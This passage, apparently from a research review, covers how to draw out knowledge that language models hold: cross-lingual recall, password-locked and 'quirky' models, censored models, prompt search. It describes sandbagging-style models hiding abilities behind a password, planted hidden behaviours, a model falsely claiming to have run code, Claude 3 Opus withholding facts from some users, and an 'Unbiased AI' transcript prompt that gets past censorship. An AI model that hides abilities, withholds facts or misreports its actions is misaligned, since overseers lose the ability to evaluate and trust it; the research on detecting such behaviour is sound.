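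Another reason to expect other prompts to help is that the probe tests recognition. It reads the model's internal state after the model has processed both the question and a proposed answer. As in the multiple-choice tests by Lin and colleagues, seeing the name may let a model use a link it has learned in only one direction, such as from an author to a book. If so, the model can recall the fact in some contexts but not others, like the facts that Calderon and colleagues found with passages from Wikipedia. Researchers could test this by asking each question in the 7.2% in several wordings, in reverse, and as multiple choice with the model's own wrong answers as options.

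### Larger models

Gekhman and colleagues used small models because sampling and marking so many answers takes a lot of computation. The evidence from larger models is indirect. Ashuach and colleagues found the same overall pattern in Qwen3-32B as in their smaller models, but they predicted from the question whether the model would answer correctly, rather than ranking answers.

The closest comparison comes from the later experiments on thinking, in which Gekhman and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro about the same four relations. They used no probes, but the gains from thinking show that repeated sampling without it had understated what these models could recall. Thinking helped the less accurate models more, which the researchers take as a sign that weaker models have more hidden knowledge. It might also mean that stronger models had fewer wrong answers left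 to correct, although the researchers measured the gain relative to each model's starting score.

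## Facts available in one language and not in another

Language is a good test of framing because a translated question asks for the same fact in entirely different words, and researchers can sometimes identify the language in which a model probably learned the fact. In early 2025, the best models lost about a third of their correct answers when questions about such facts were asked in another language. Models can recover some of those answers by trying several times or switching language, so the errors weren't all simply failures to learn the facts.

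Translation is an imperfect test because it also changes how well the model understands the question and how the names are written. A wrong answer in Japanese could come from the model's weak Japanese or an unfamiliar spelling.

### Articles that exist in one language

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models had probably learned in only one language. The Google-led team sampled Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages (English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Portuguese and Spanish). Gemini wrote a question from the opening of each article, and human checkers removed questions about general knowledge. The team translated the remaining 384 questions into the other 11 languages, making 4,608 in all.

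Their main example is the question of who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer is Tobias Meister, whose only Wikipedia article is in German. The question should be easy for a model to answer in German. In Korean, the model has to connect the Korean spelling of Pitt's name with something it learned in German, recall Meister, and write his name in Korean. A mistake at any step gives a wrong answer.

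The researchers measured how often a model was right in both the source language and the language of the question. They also calculated a transfer score, which is the same rate among only the questions the model got right in the source language. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the model's accuracy in the source language.

| Model | Right in source language | Right in both | Transfer score |
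|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 34.6% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 18% | 7.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

These averages seem to include each question in its own source language, where transfer is automatic. Excluding those cases would lower Gemini 2.0 Pro's 65% to about 62%.

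However, a low transfer score doesn't always mean that a fact is tied to a language. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, point out that the score also depends on how reliably the model answers in the source language. Suppose a model's chance s of answering a question is the same in every language, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Its transfer score would be

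∫ s² ds / ∫ s ds = (1/3) / (1/2) = 67%

which is what GPT-4o scored. Real success rates are probably bunched nearer to 0 and 1, so a model with perfect transfer would score higher than this. But some of the apparent loss must be random variation between answers.

Transfer also varied too much across language pairs to be explained by chance alone. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian, though there were only 16 German questions). Facts transferred easily between languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the others.

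### Reading a fact and recalling it

Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly helpful hints. Telling it to use knowledge from other languages barely raised the share of questions it got right in both languages, from 34.5% to 35.3%. Naming the source language raised the share to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%. A title such as "Tobias Meister" can give away the answer, but the name of a language rarely can. When the prompt included the passage itself, still in the source language, the model scored 94.3%. It could evidently read in one language and answer in another, so its main difficulty was recall.

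A newer test supports this for strong models but not for small ones. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of Wikipedia articles in which only the non-English one contained the answer. The facts dated from after the models' training, so the models had to read them rather than recall them. The five larger models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the article's language. Three open models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English, so a gap between languages in models of that size can appear even when recall is not involved.

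In other cases, models seem unable to give the fact in any language. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about official statistics, such as the fertility rate, for Nigeria, the UK and the US. They asked them in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. In English, the models averaged about 50% for the UK and US but only 20% for Nigeria. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by 9 points for Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points for the other two countries.

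Letting the models answer the Nigerian questions in English changed accuracy by less than 2 points, so writing the answer in Yorùbá wasn't the main obstacle. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that a model that fails in Yorùbá doesn't know the fact, but that is too strong, because the models did better when the question was also in English. Failure in all five languages doesn't prove that a fact is missing either, since none of the questions included the kind of context that helped on WikiProfile.

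### Choosing a better language

If a model recalls a fact more easily in the language it learned it in, asking in that language should help. But most models are better at English in general, which can hide this benefit. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports that no model did better in any of 13 local languages than in English on questions with no cultural content.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) reports that four frontier models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on region-specific questions in the original language than in English, while 18 of 20 open models did better in English. Even the frontier models answered some questions correctly only in English, and these made up 27% to 39% of the questions they got right in just one of the two languages. Some of these differences on individual questions are probably noise.

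*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) finds that, with other factors held fixed, asking and answering in the language of the material raised accuracy by 17 points for Korean, 19 for Hindi, and about 10 for Chinese and Japanese. Matching the language of only the question or only the answer gave part of the gain.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested whether a model can choose the language itself. All six models they tested on the ECLeKTic questions improved, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detailed scores below appear to come from one model.

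| What the model did | One answer | 13 answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly in the language of the question | 38.4% | – |
| Reasoned in that language first | 44.6% | 50.6% |
| Translated the question into English | 47.6% | – |
| Translated it into the source language, named in the prompt | 51.0% | – |
| Worked out where the fact came from, then chose a language | 53.1% | 59.3% |

Reasoning alone added 6 points, and choosing a language added another 8.5. Some of those 8.5 points could come from thinking about the fact's origin, which might bring up related facts, as listing the kings of Nepal did for Gemini. But translating into the source language without thinking about the fact's origin still beat reasoning in the original language by 6 points.

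One example is an Italian question about where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. The model answered the University of Buenos Aires when it went through English, but correctly named the National University of La Plata when it chose Spanish. His name is spelled the same in all three languages, so spelling can't explain the difference, but chance could, since there is only one answer from each route.

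In another example, the model was asked in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district. It translated the name into English as "Prikon district" and found no answer. In Spanish, it restored the correct name and answered PRECONSA. Because the company and the district share a name, the model may have needed only the correct spelling.

Repeated tries in the original language recover most of these facts too. The model was right at least once on 71.6% of questions when it made 13 attempts in the language of the question, and on 79.3% when the attempts were spread across languages. The difference was 3 to 5 points for languages that use the Latin alphabet and 12 to 16 points for Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Hebrew. Diskind and colleagues acknowledge that these totals include lucky guesses. Still, the results suggest that few of the facts were completely out of reach in the original language,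 and that switching languages helps most when the scripts differ.

### Separate stores or a shared one

Researchers were measuring consistency across languages before they could identify where a fact came from. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, had models rank about ten possible answers to each question in 17 languages. For each question, they compared the rankings in two languages:

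consistency = Σ_j w_j × P@j, where w_j = e^(N−j) / Σ_k e^(N−k)

Here N is the number of candidates and P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. The top choice carries about 63% of the weight. A model can score well by giving the same wrong answer in both languages, so the score does not measure accuracy.

BLOOM-3b, an open multilingual model, averaged 25% consistency between languages, which means its top choices in two languages can't have matched more than about 40% of the time on average. A fivefold increase in size raised consistency by only 2 points. When the researchers edited a few facts into a model in English, the changes carried over only to languages already highly consistent with English. This suggests some languages share stored facts more than others.

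The most direct evidence that models store facts separately for each language comes from controlling their training data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes training an English model further on Persian text after removing every mention of the people and things in the test. The model showed very little sign that it could use its English facts in Persian. But the removal also meant that it never saw the names in Persian script, so it might have had the facts in a shared store and been unable to tell who or what the question was about.

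*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) finds that models recall facts more consistently across languages when they are better at translating the names involved, and that supplying matching names in the prompt substantially improves both recall and consistency.

Other experiments suggest that the model finds the fact but fails to express it in the answer. Researchers can apply a model's output formula to the vector at an earlier layer to see which words rank highest at that point. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports that models first process the relation and find the answer in a form shared between languages, then convert it to the target language in the final layers. Skipping some of the final computation improved accuracy. *PolyFact* (2026) reports that in some cases the English form of the correct answer ranked high in the later layers while the target-language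 form stayed low. Training the model to give consistent answers raised the rank of the target-language form.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that in 21.7% of one model's errors, the model had the answer in English but gave the wrong one in the target language. The remaining errors, nearly four-fifths, had other causes. When asked simply to translate the answers, the model got 56.1% right, compared with 21.3% when asked to recall them. It could often translate an answer but didn't do so while answering a question.

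### The same answers, more scattered

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model usually prefers the same answer in both languages but is less sure of it in the second. It models the answer probabilities as softmax(α_s z) in the source language and softmax(α_t z) in the second, where z is the vector of answer scores and α_t is smaller than α_s. The smaller multiplier acts like a higher temperature. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and ten wrong answers 1% each. Halving the scores lowers the right answer to 49%, though it is still the most likely answer.

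If this is correct, combining several answers should bring the results in the two languages closer together. It did so for all five models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and raised transfer scores by up to 12 points. The researchers estimate that scatter explains the difference on about 90% of ECLeKTic questions.

That estimate may be too high. It compares average answers, and varied guesses can have a similar average even if the model doesn't favour the right answer. Asked in languages other than Hindi when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave years averaging 1991.7, close to the correct 1992. If its answers were only scattered around the correct year, that year would still be the most likely answer, but at a temperature of zero the model always answered 1986. Piratla and colleagues attribute this to the zero temperature itself, which may have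 changed the text leading up to the answer.

The results from Diskind and colleagues also suggest that the effect of language is more than random variation between answers. Even with 13 answers combined in each case, letting the model choose its language scored almost 9 points higher than keeping it in the original language.

### Newer models

Bajpai and colleagues compared 20 models released between 2024 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4. To separate better transfer from better knowledge, they asked each question ten times per language and fitted

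t ≈ m × s

where s is the model's success rate on a question in the source language and t its average rate in the others. The slope m is 1 if the model does equally well in every language. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B both had a slope of about 0.82, although the larger one got 25.4% right in the other languages and the smaller one 18.0%. The larger model knew more but was no better at carrying it across.

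By this measure, transfer has clearly improved over time, but more slowly with model size. Bajpai and colleagues consider the gap nearly closed on a mathematics test and a broad multiple-choice test, both of which depend more on reasoning than on obscure facts, but they don't claim the same for ECLeKTic.

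## Models trained to answer correctly only for a given name or password

Methods of measuring a model's knowledge are hard to check on an ordinary model, because nobody has an independent record of what it knows. To avoid this problem, some researchers train a model to answer well when the prompt contains a particular name or password, and badly when it doesn't. They know how well the model does with the cue, so they can leave the cue out and see how much of that performance a method recovers. These experiments show that training can make a model's answers depend on a single word in the prompt. In many of them, a little more training removed the dependence.

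### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is Bob. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions, with a different rule for Bob's errors in each set, and trained eight base models on each set separately. This produced 96 "quirky" models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

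| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Yes if it lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this sum correct? | True if the result is the right answer with its first digit raised by one |
| Does the first sentence imply or contradict the second? | Depends on whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |

Bob therefore puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south.

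The researchers trained probes on prompts that named Alice and tested them on prompts that named Bob. With Alice, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to read either. With Bob they often differ, which reveals what the probe learned. The researchers scored each probe by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts it recovered:

share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

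The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type had an average AUC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap.

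Naming Bob changed the models' answers but removed almost no information about the correct ones. A probe trained on the correct answers in Bob's own prompts had an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. Probes on the middle layers still tracked the correct answers in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answers instead. The models may have computed the correct answer first and replaced it later, though a probe can't show that a model used the information the probe detected.

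In the harder test, recovery was 92% for hemispheres but 40% for science questions. For book authorship, the floor and ceiling were both 0.64, so there was no gap to recover. The quirky models therefore can't confirm that probes work on obscure facts about authorship, one of the four relations in *Inside-Out*. The probes were also sensitive to prompts. When Mallen and colleagues used at least ten templates instead of one for Mistral-7B, average recovery across all the probing methods fell from 63% to 41%.

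Some of the questions ask whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern hemisphere. For Sydney, the right answer is yes, because Bob wrongly believes it is. A model that says yes may be accurately reporting a character's belief, like an author writing a character who is wrong about the boiling point of water.

### Truthful and untruthful sources

Mallen and colleagues chose which name to pair with correct answers. Ordinary training text also comes from sources that vary in reliability, and Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group these sources into truthful and untruthful characters. This is a narrower version of the idea that models imitate authors. If it is right, a model should begin to adopt one character as it processes the question, and training it to be truthful on some topics should make it more truthful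 on others.

They tested both predictions on Alpaca, an early open chat model, using the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A probe that read only the question predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be true. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable. They then trained Alpaca on either true or false answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, and on a separate set of misconceptions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The table gives the share of answers that human markers judged truthful.

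| Further training | New TruthfulQA questions | BIG-bench misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The training questions were factually unrelated to the test questions, so they can't have supplied the answers. Training on a fifth of the data worked as well as training on four-fifths, which also suggests that training changed a general tendency. But the gain on BIG-bench was only five points, with a margin of error of about ten. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so some of the larger gain on that test may come from learning to reject the premise of a question. Training on false answers clearly lowered scores on both sets. As with personas, it was easier to make a model less accurate than to make it more accurate.

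To test where such characters come from, the researchers trained a very small model from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Each equation began with a letter naming its source. Truthful sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones used it at most 20% of the time.

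In one version of the data, sources A and B were truthful on all four operators and C was untruthful on all of them. In the other, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators. Four more sources, D to G, appeared with only three of the operators, ranging from D, which was untruthful on all three, to G, which was truthful on all three. The researchers then tested the model's predictions for these four sources on the fourth operator.

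In the first version, the model predicted true answers for G and false ones for D. In the second, its predictions showed no clear pattern, and it tended to predict false answers even for G. The training data included true answers for every operator in both versions, but the second version lacked a consistent group of truthful sources to which the model could match G.

Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal states, whichever source the equation named. Accuracy was 92% to 100% for the true answer and 79% to 96% for the false one, against at most 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model seems to have computed both answers and used the source's letter to choose between them. It learned to do this through ordinary next-token training alone, but the data labelled every source explicitly. Real text rarely labels sources so neatly, and reliable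 sources sometimes disagree.

### What a few demonstrations restore

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) asked when further training can elicit an ability that prompts fail to bring out. In their terms, a model exhibits an ability under a given prompt if it performs well with that prompt, and it possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A prompt isn't reasonable if it provides the ability. To test French vocabulary, for example, one can ask the model to imitate a translator but can't include a French dictionary.

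The team trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The tasks included writing code, solving math problems, explaining bugs and answering MMLU questions. The team then trained these models further, without the password, on correct answers from other sources.

For tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A single solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. MMLU required a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer carries little information. Results were similar when the format of the prompt, rather than a password, unlocked the ability, so the experiment is relevant to cases like chess, where the layout of a game record seems to have had a similar effect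 unintentionally.

Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance across the whole test, and when a model was locked on both coding and mathematics, examples of one improved its performance on the other. This often worked even when each area had its own password. Training on one MMLU subject unlocked others less consistently, and demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest.

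Models trained on Llama-7B's answers, which were often incorrect, did better than Llama-7B but stayed below their own performance with the password, however many examples they saw. The ability to explain bugs never fully recovered either, probably because the models couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. Training that only rewarded correct answers, without demonstrations, recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining bugs. It worked much less well when the locked model was so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward, as in mathematics.

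A low score after further training is therefore good evidence that the model lacks the ability only if the demonstrations were good or the model was right often enough at the start for rewards to work. A high score can also mislead, because long enough training may teach the ability rather than reveal it.

### Prompting compared with further training

Greenblatt and colleagues warned that their models were a poor test of prompting, because they had not tried to make the locks resist it. Later studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), have compared prompting with further training. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), *The Elicitation Game* reported that only further training brought out a hidden ability to write code.

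On a test with short answers, prompting did better. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on two locked versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. It also tests versions locked by circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal states. The table shows accuracy and, for the two kinds of further training, the standard deviation over five trials.

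| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Supplying the start of the reply | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Training a small add-on | 39.2% ± 11.9 | 21.5% ± 11.0 | 55.2% ± 5.2 | 34.0% ± 10.6 |
| Training all the weights | 28.2% ± 17.1 | 17.8% ± 4.2 | 58.4% ± 2.3 | 29.4% ± 10.7 |

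None of these methods did best on every model. With five worked examples, the circuit-broken base model seemed hardly capable of the task, but supplying the start of its reply more than doubled its score. Someone who relied on training would have badly underestimated both password-locked models. The highest score in a column is still only a lower bound on a model's ability. For the circuit-broken instruct model, directly changing selected parts of the network raised accuracy to 39.2%, above anything in the table.

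The poor results from further training on the password-locked models are hard to reconcile with those of Greenblatt and colleagues, who restored most of the locked performance on MMLU. The large differences between trials suggest that the examples and settings matter a lot. *Reference-Grafting* also treats further training as the standard to match, and reports that altering internal states does as well on 11 password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters. On locked Mistral models released by an earlier team, this method closed 94% and 99% of the gap between performance with and without the password, but on Gemma-2-9B it closed only 44%.

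### Facts that models withhold after censorship training

Some released models withhold knowledge in a similar way, though not because researchers trained them to. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such topics and checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts. The models often refused or made false claims, but sometimes answered correctly.

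They tested each method by collecting ten replies to each question, and counted a fact as recovered if the replies stated it more often than they contradicted it. Without any special method, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty that contained nothing about the censored topics, it gave 73%, so the facts must already have been in the model.

Prompts also worked. One of the most effective dropped the chat format and gave the model a transcript to continue, in which a censored AI had dodged the question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to reply. This persona brought out facts that the default assistant tended to withhold, whereas expert personas rarely brought out extra facts in ordinary factual tests. The difference may be that censorship training had taught the assistant to withhold these facts. Part of the gain came from the format's longer replies,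 which had room for more facts.

Filling the prompt with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions was about as effective in the larger models tested, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. In the Qwen3 models, even examples of random chat made the replies more honest. Casademunt and colleagues think a long context may weaken the effect of the censorship training. No method removed all the false answers.

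The models sometimes gave these facts in reply to plain questions, so the facts aren't tied to one cue. The researchers chose questions that sometimes drew out these facts over ones that the models always refused. The models could also judge their own false answers almost as accurately as an uncensored model could. They were withholding facts they could recall, as Claude 3 Opus did with less educated foreign users.

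### From planted cues to natural ones

Models with planted locks prove that a model can hold knowledge it shows only after a narrow cue, but they don't establish whether ordinary training creates such cues, or how often. A lock added in a short final stage of training may also be easier to remove than one that forms while the model first learns a fact. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with 18-million-parameter models trained on a toy task, applying a series of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though the amounts were still small.

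A dependence on the prompt that arises naturally could also be more complicated than a password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that the locked models had first been trained to do the task well, so their strong answers may have been easier to elicit than those of a model that had learned an ability incidentally.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from ordinary models, though about behaviour rather than facts. The researchers first gave models bad habits, such as leaving out obvious safety warnings, that appeared only after a cue in the system prompt. Ten kinds of prompt without the cue did not distinguish these models from controls. The researchers then trained 5% of each model's parameters on examples that openly showed the habit. The models that already had the habit learned to show it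 more readily than the controls.

Kane and colleagues applied the same test to Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. Their ordinary test prompts had shown no sign of this, and other researchers had found it only through a large automated search. Training a tenth or less of the add-on's parameters separated this habit from others that the search hadn't found, such as lashing out at the user. With 5% trained, the model reached 64% of its score from training the whole add-on, compared with 0% for the two control habits. This suggests that ordinary development can leave a model with behaviour that most prompts miss, but they haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a real case.

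A similar test could look for hidden facts. Researchers would train an ordinary model briefly on one set of questions and test it on unrelated ones, so that the training couldn't supply the answers. In the password-locked models, a little training in one area often restored performance in others. If a similar general block were hiding facts in ordinary models, scores on the unrelated questions should jump. Ma and Hewitt's results are evidence against a large block on obscure facts, at least in GPT-OSS-20B, because training on TriviaQA barely raised its score on SimpleQA. The test might miss facts that each depend on a separate cue.

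To find facts that ordinary training has tied to a cue, researchers would need to control a model's training data from the start. They could put invented facts into realistic text, some always under a single byline and others spread across many sources, with each fact repeated equally often. If the model could answer ordinary questions about the facts from many sources but needed the byline to recall the others, that would show that ordinary training can tie a fact to a cue. Varying the number of repetitions would show whether the dependence fades as the model learns a fact better, and further training on other facts would show how persistent the dependence is.

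## Whether one prompt could draw out everything

No researcher has found a prompt that gets the best out of a language model on every task and question. Automatic searches can find a better prompt for one model on one task, but the same prompt often helps other models less and sometimes makes them worse. The nearest thing to a universal prompt is an instruction to follow a procedure, such as thinking before answering, but how much that helps also depends on the task.

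Even if every task has a prompt that works well for it, there may be no prompt that works well for every task. In the same way, everyone has a birthday, but no day is everyone's birthday. Suppose a model's answers to three questions under three prompts look like this:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Question 2 | Right | Wrong | Right |
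| Question 3 | Wrong | Right | Right |

Each prompt scores 67%, but together they cover all three questions. An evaluator who used only one prompt would miss the model's ability to answer one of them.

However, as with the BERT templates, a right answer under some prompt may just be luck. On a question with four options, the chance of at least one right answer in ten independent guesses is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Given ten prompts, a model that knew nothing would appear to know the answer to nearly every question. Repeating each combination of prompt and question would reveal the guessing. A model that guesses would get about 6 of 25 tries right under every prompt, while a prompt that brought out the fact should do much better.

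### When the best template depends on the question

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how closely real prompts resemble this grid. For this master's thesis he trained four base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. Each test dataset had between 5 and 15 templates written by people. He compared two measures of how much the template matters:

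local span = average over questions of (best score − worst score)

global span = best template's average score − worst template's average score

The local span lets the best and worst templates differ from question to question, while the global span fixes them for the whole dataset. The global span can't be larger, because no single template can beat the best template on each question. He then calculated

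interaction share = 1 − global span / local span

If one template is best on every question and another is always worst, the share is 0%. In the grid above, it is 100% because the local span is 100 points and the global span is zero.

Averaged over the four models, the share was 54%, so comparing only the templates' averages hid more than half the variation on individual questions. A single template was rarely best throughout. The share was highest on ANLI, where models judge whether one text follows from another, and on WiC, where they judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, where they choose how a passage continues, because a few templates did badly on almost every question.

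A high share doesn't mean that different templates bring out different knowledge, because guessing also produces a high share. Suppose a model guesses independently on 1,000 yes-or-no questions under nine templates. Nearly every question will get at least one right and one wrong answer, so the local span will be almost 100 points. The templates' averages will all be near 50%, with a gap of about 5 points between the highest and lowest, so the interaction share will be about 95%. The smallest model's share on WiC, which had nine templates, was 93%. Sadrieh always took the model's most likely tokens, so random sampling didn't affect his results, but a template can still change which of two nearly tied answers the model gives, even when no knowledge is involved. The 54% is good evidence that choosing one best template can't remove most of the variation, but it doesn't show how many facts each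 template adds.

### Searching for better prompts

Researchers began automating the search for good prompts before chat models were common. Early methods such as AutoPrompt changed individual tokens. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from 2022, had a language model propose instructions from a few examples of a task, then tested the proposals and kept the best. Optimization by Prompting (OPRO), from 2023, gave the model its earlier instructions with their scores and asked for a better one. Most later methods vary this loop of proposing, testing and revising.

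The search can produce prompts that people would be unlikely to think of. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested three open models on school maths problems with 60 system prompts. One was blank, and the others combined openings such as "You are an expert mathematician" with endings such as "This will be fun!" They then used each model to search for its own prompt. In the best-known result, Llama2-70B's system prompt asked it to "plot a course through this turbulence", and its answer began with a captain's log in the style of Star Trek. Battle and Gollapudi concluded that an affinity for Star Trek could improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

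The figures don't support that conclusion. On the 50 problems used for the search, the Star Trek prompt scored 66%. On 50 other problems it scored 52%, compared with 60% for no system prompt and 56% for the worst of the 60 handwritten combinations. With so few problems, the standard error is about 7 points, so the prompt may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The largest test, with 100 new problems, had similar results. The models reasoned step by step in every case shown in the table.

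| Model | No system prompt | Range of the 60 combinations | Prompt found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 35% to 44% | 39% |
| Llama2-13B | 47% | 41% to 49% | 46% |
| Llama2-70B | 63% | 62% to 70% | 60% |

The researchers averaged the scores on new problems with those on the problems used for the search, and preferred the automatic prompts on that basis. The automatic prompts beat the best handwritten ones by 15 to 22 points on the search problems, but that comparison favours them because they were chosen for doing well on those problems.

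More recent methods get more information out of each attempt. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model reads records of failed attempts, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. The method keeps any prompt that does best on some of the examples, even if its average score is lower, so a prompt that handles one kind of question well can contribute to the final version. The paper reports that the method beat a form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average across six tasks while using up to 35 times fewer attempts.

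How much such methods help depends on the model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, including GEPA, on eight models. They ran each method on each model three times, using 559 chess puzzles to search for a prompt and another 559 to test it. Every search started from the prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

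Four of the eight models improved significantly under at least one method. The study didn't correct for testing many combinations of model and method, but 14 of the 43 combinations in which the prompt changed produced a significant gain, and chance alone would produce about two. The largest gain was for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which went from 26.3% to 33.9%. No method raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna, and one that added worked examples lowered it from 31.7% to 23.2%. The best method varied from model to model.

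The winning prompts also differed in content. Those for Flash Lite were about 78% examples and 22% chess advice by length, while GEPA wrote longer instructions that included formatting rules and a persona. None of the methods could change how the prompt presented the board, which was always in FEN with a list of legal moves, so they couldn't have discovered that a game record works better, as it did for GPT-4o. When an automatic search fails to improve a model's score, it rules out only the kinds of prompt it could try.

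Models that reason well may gain less from prompt search. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no gains from four families of search method on strong reasoning models, across five benchmarks. In three of five runs without a safeguard, the search produced a worse prompt. Strong reasoning models may already do much of what an optimised prompt would tell them to do, or these methods may not be good enough to find better prompts. The paper also warns against using search when a model's limitation is missing knowledge.

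### Whether good prompts carry over

If a search found a nearly universal prompt, that prompt should also help models and tasks the search never used. Lesort and colleagues tested this by giving each model the prompts found for the others. Of 49 pairings, 31 improved the score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. Of all the models, Flash Lite gained the most from the prompt found for it, but that prompt made five of the seven other models worse.

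The prompt that worked best on other models was found by searching on Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models at these puzzles. It raised the other seven models' scores by 0.2 to 3.1 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 14.5% to 17.6%, a larger gain than any search on DeepSeek had achieved. Jev chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so a prompt can't help it by fixing illegal moves or badly formatted replies. The search may therefore have had to find better chess advice, which other models could also use. This explanation fits the results, but it is based on only one model.

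The optimised prompts transferred even less well to a slightly different task. When three of the improved models played up to ten moves against Stockfish from standard openings, the prompts didn't significantly reduce the average damage the models' moves did to their own positions, as measured by Stockfish. A prompt that helps a model find a forced checkmate may not help it choose a move in a quiet position.

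Other studies find everything from good transfer to none:

| Study | What the researchers moved | Result |
|---|---|---|
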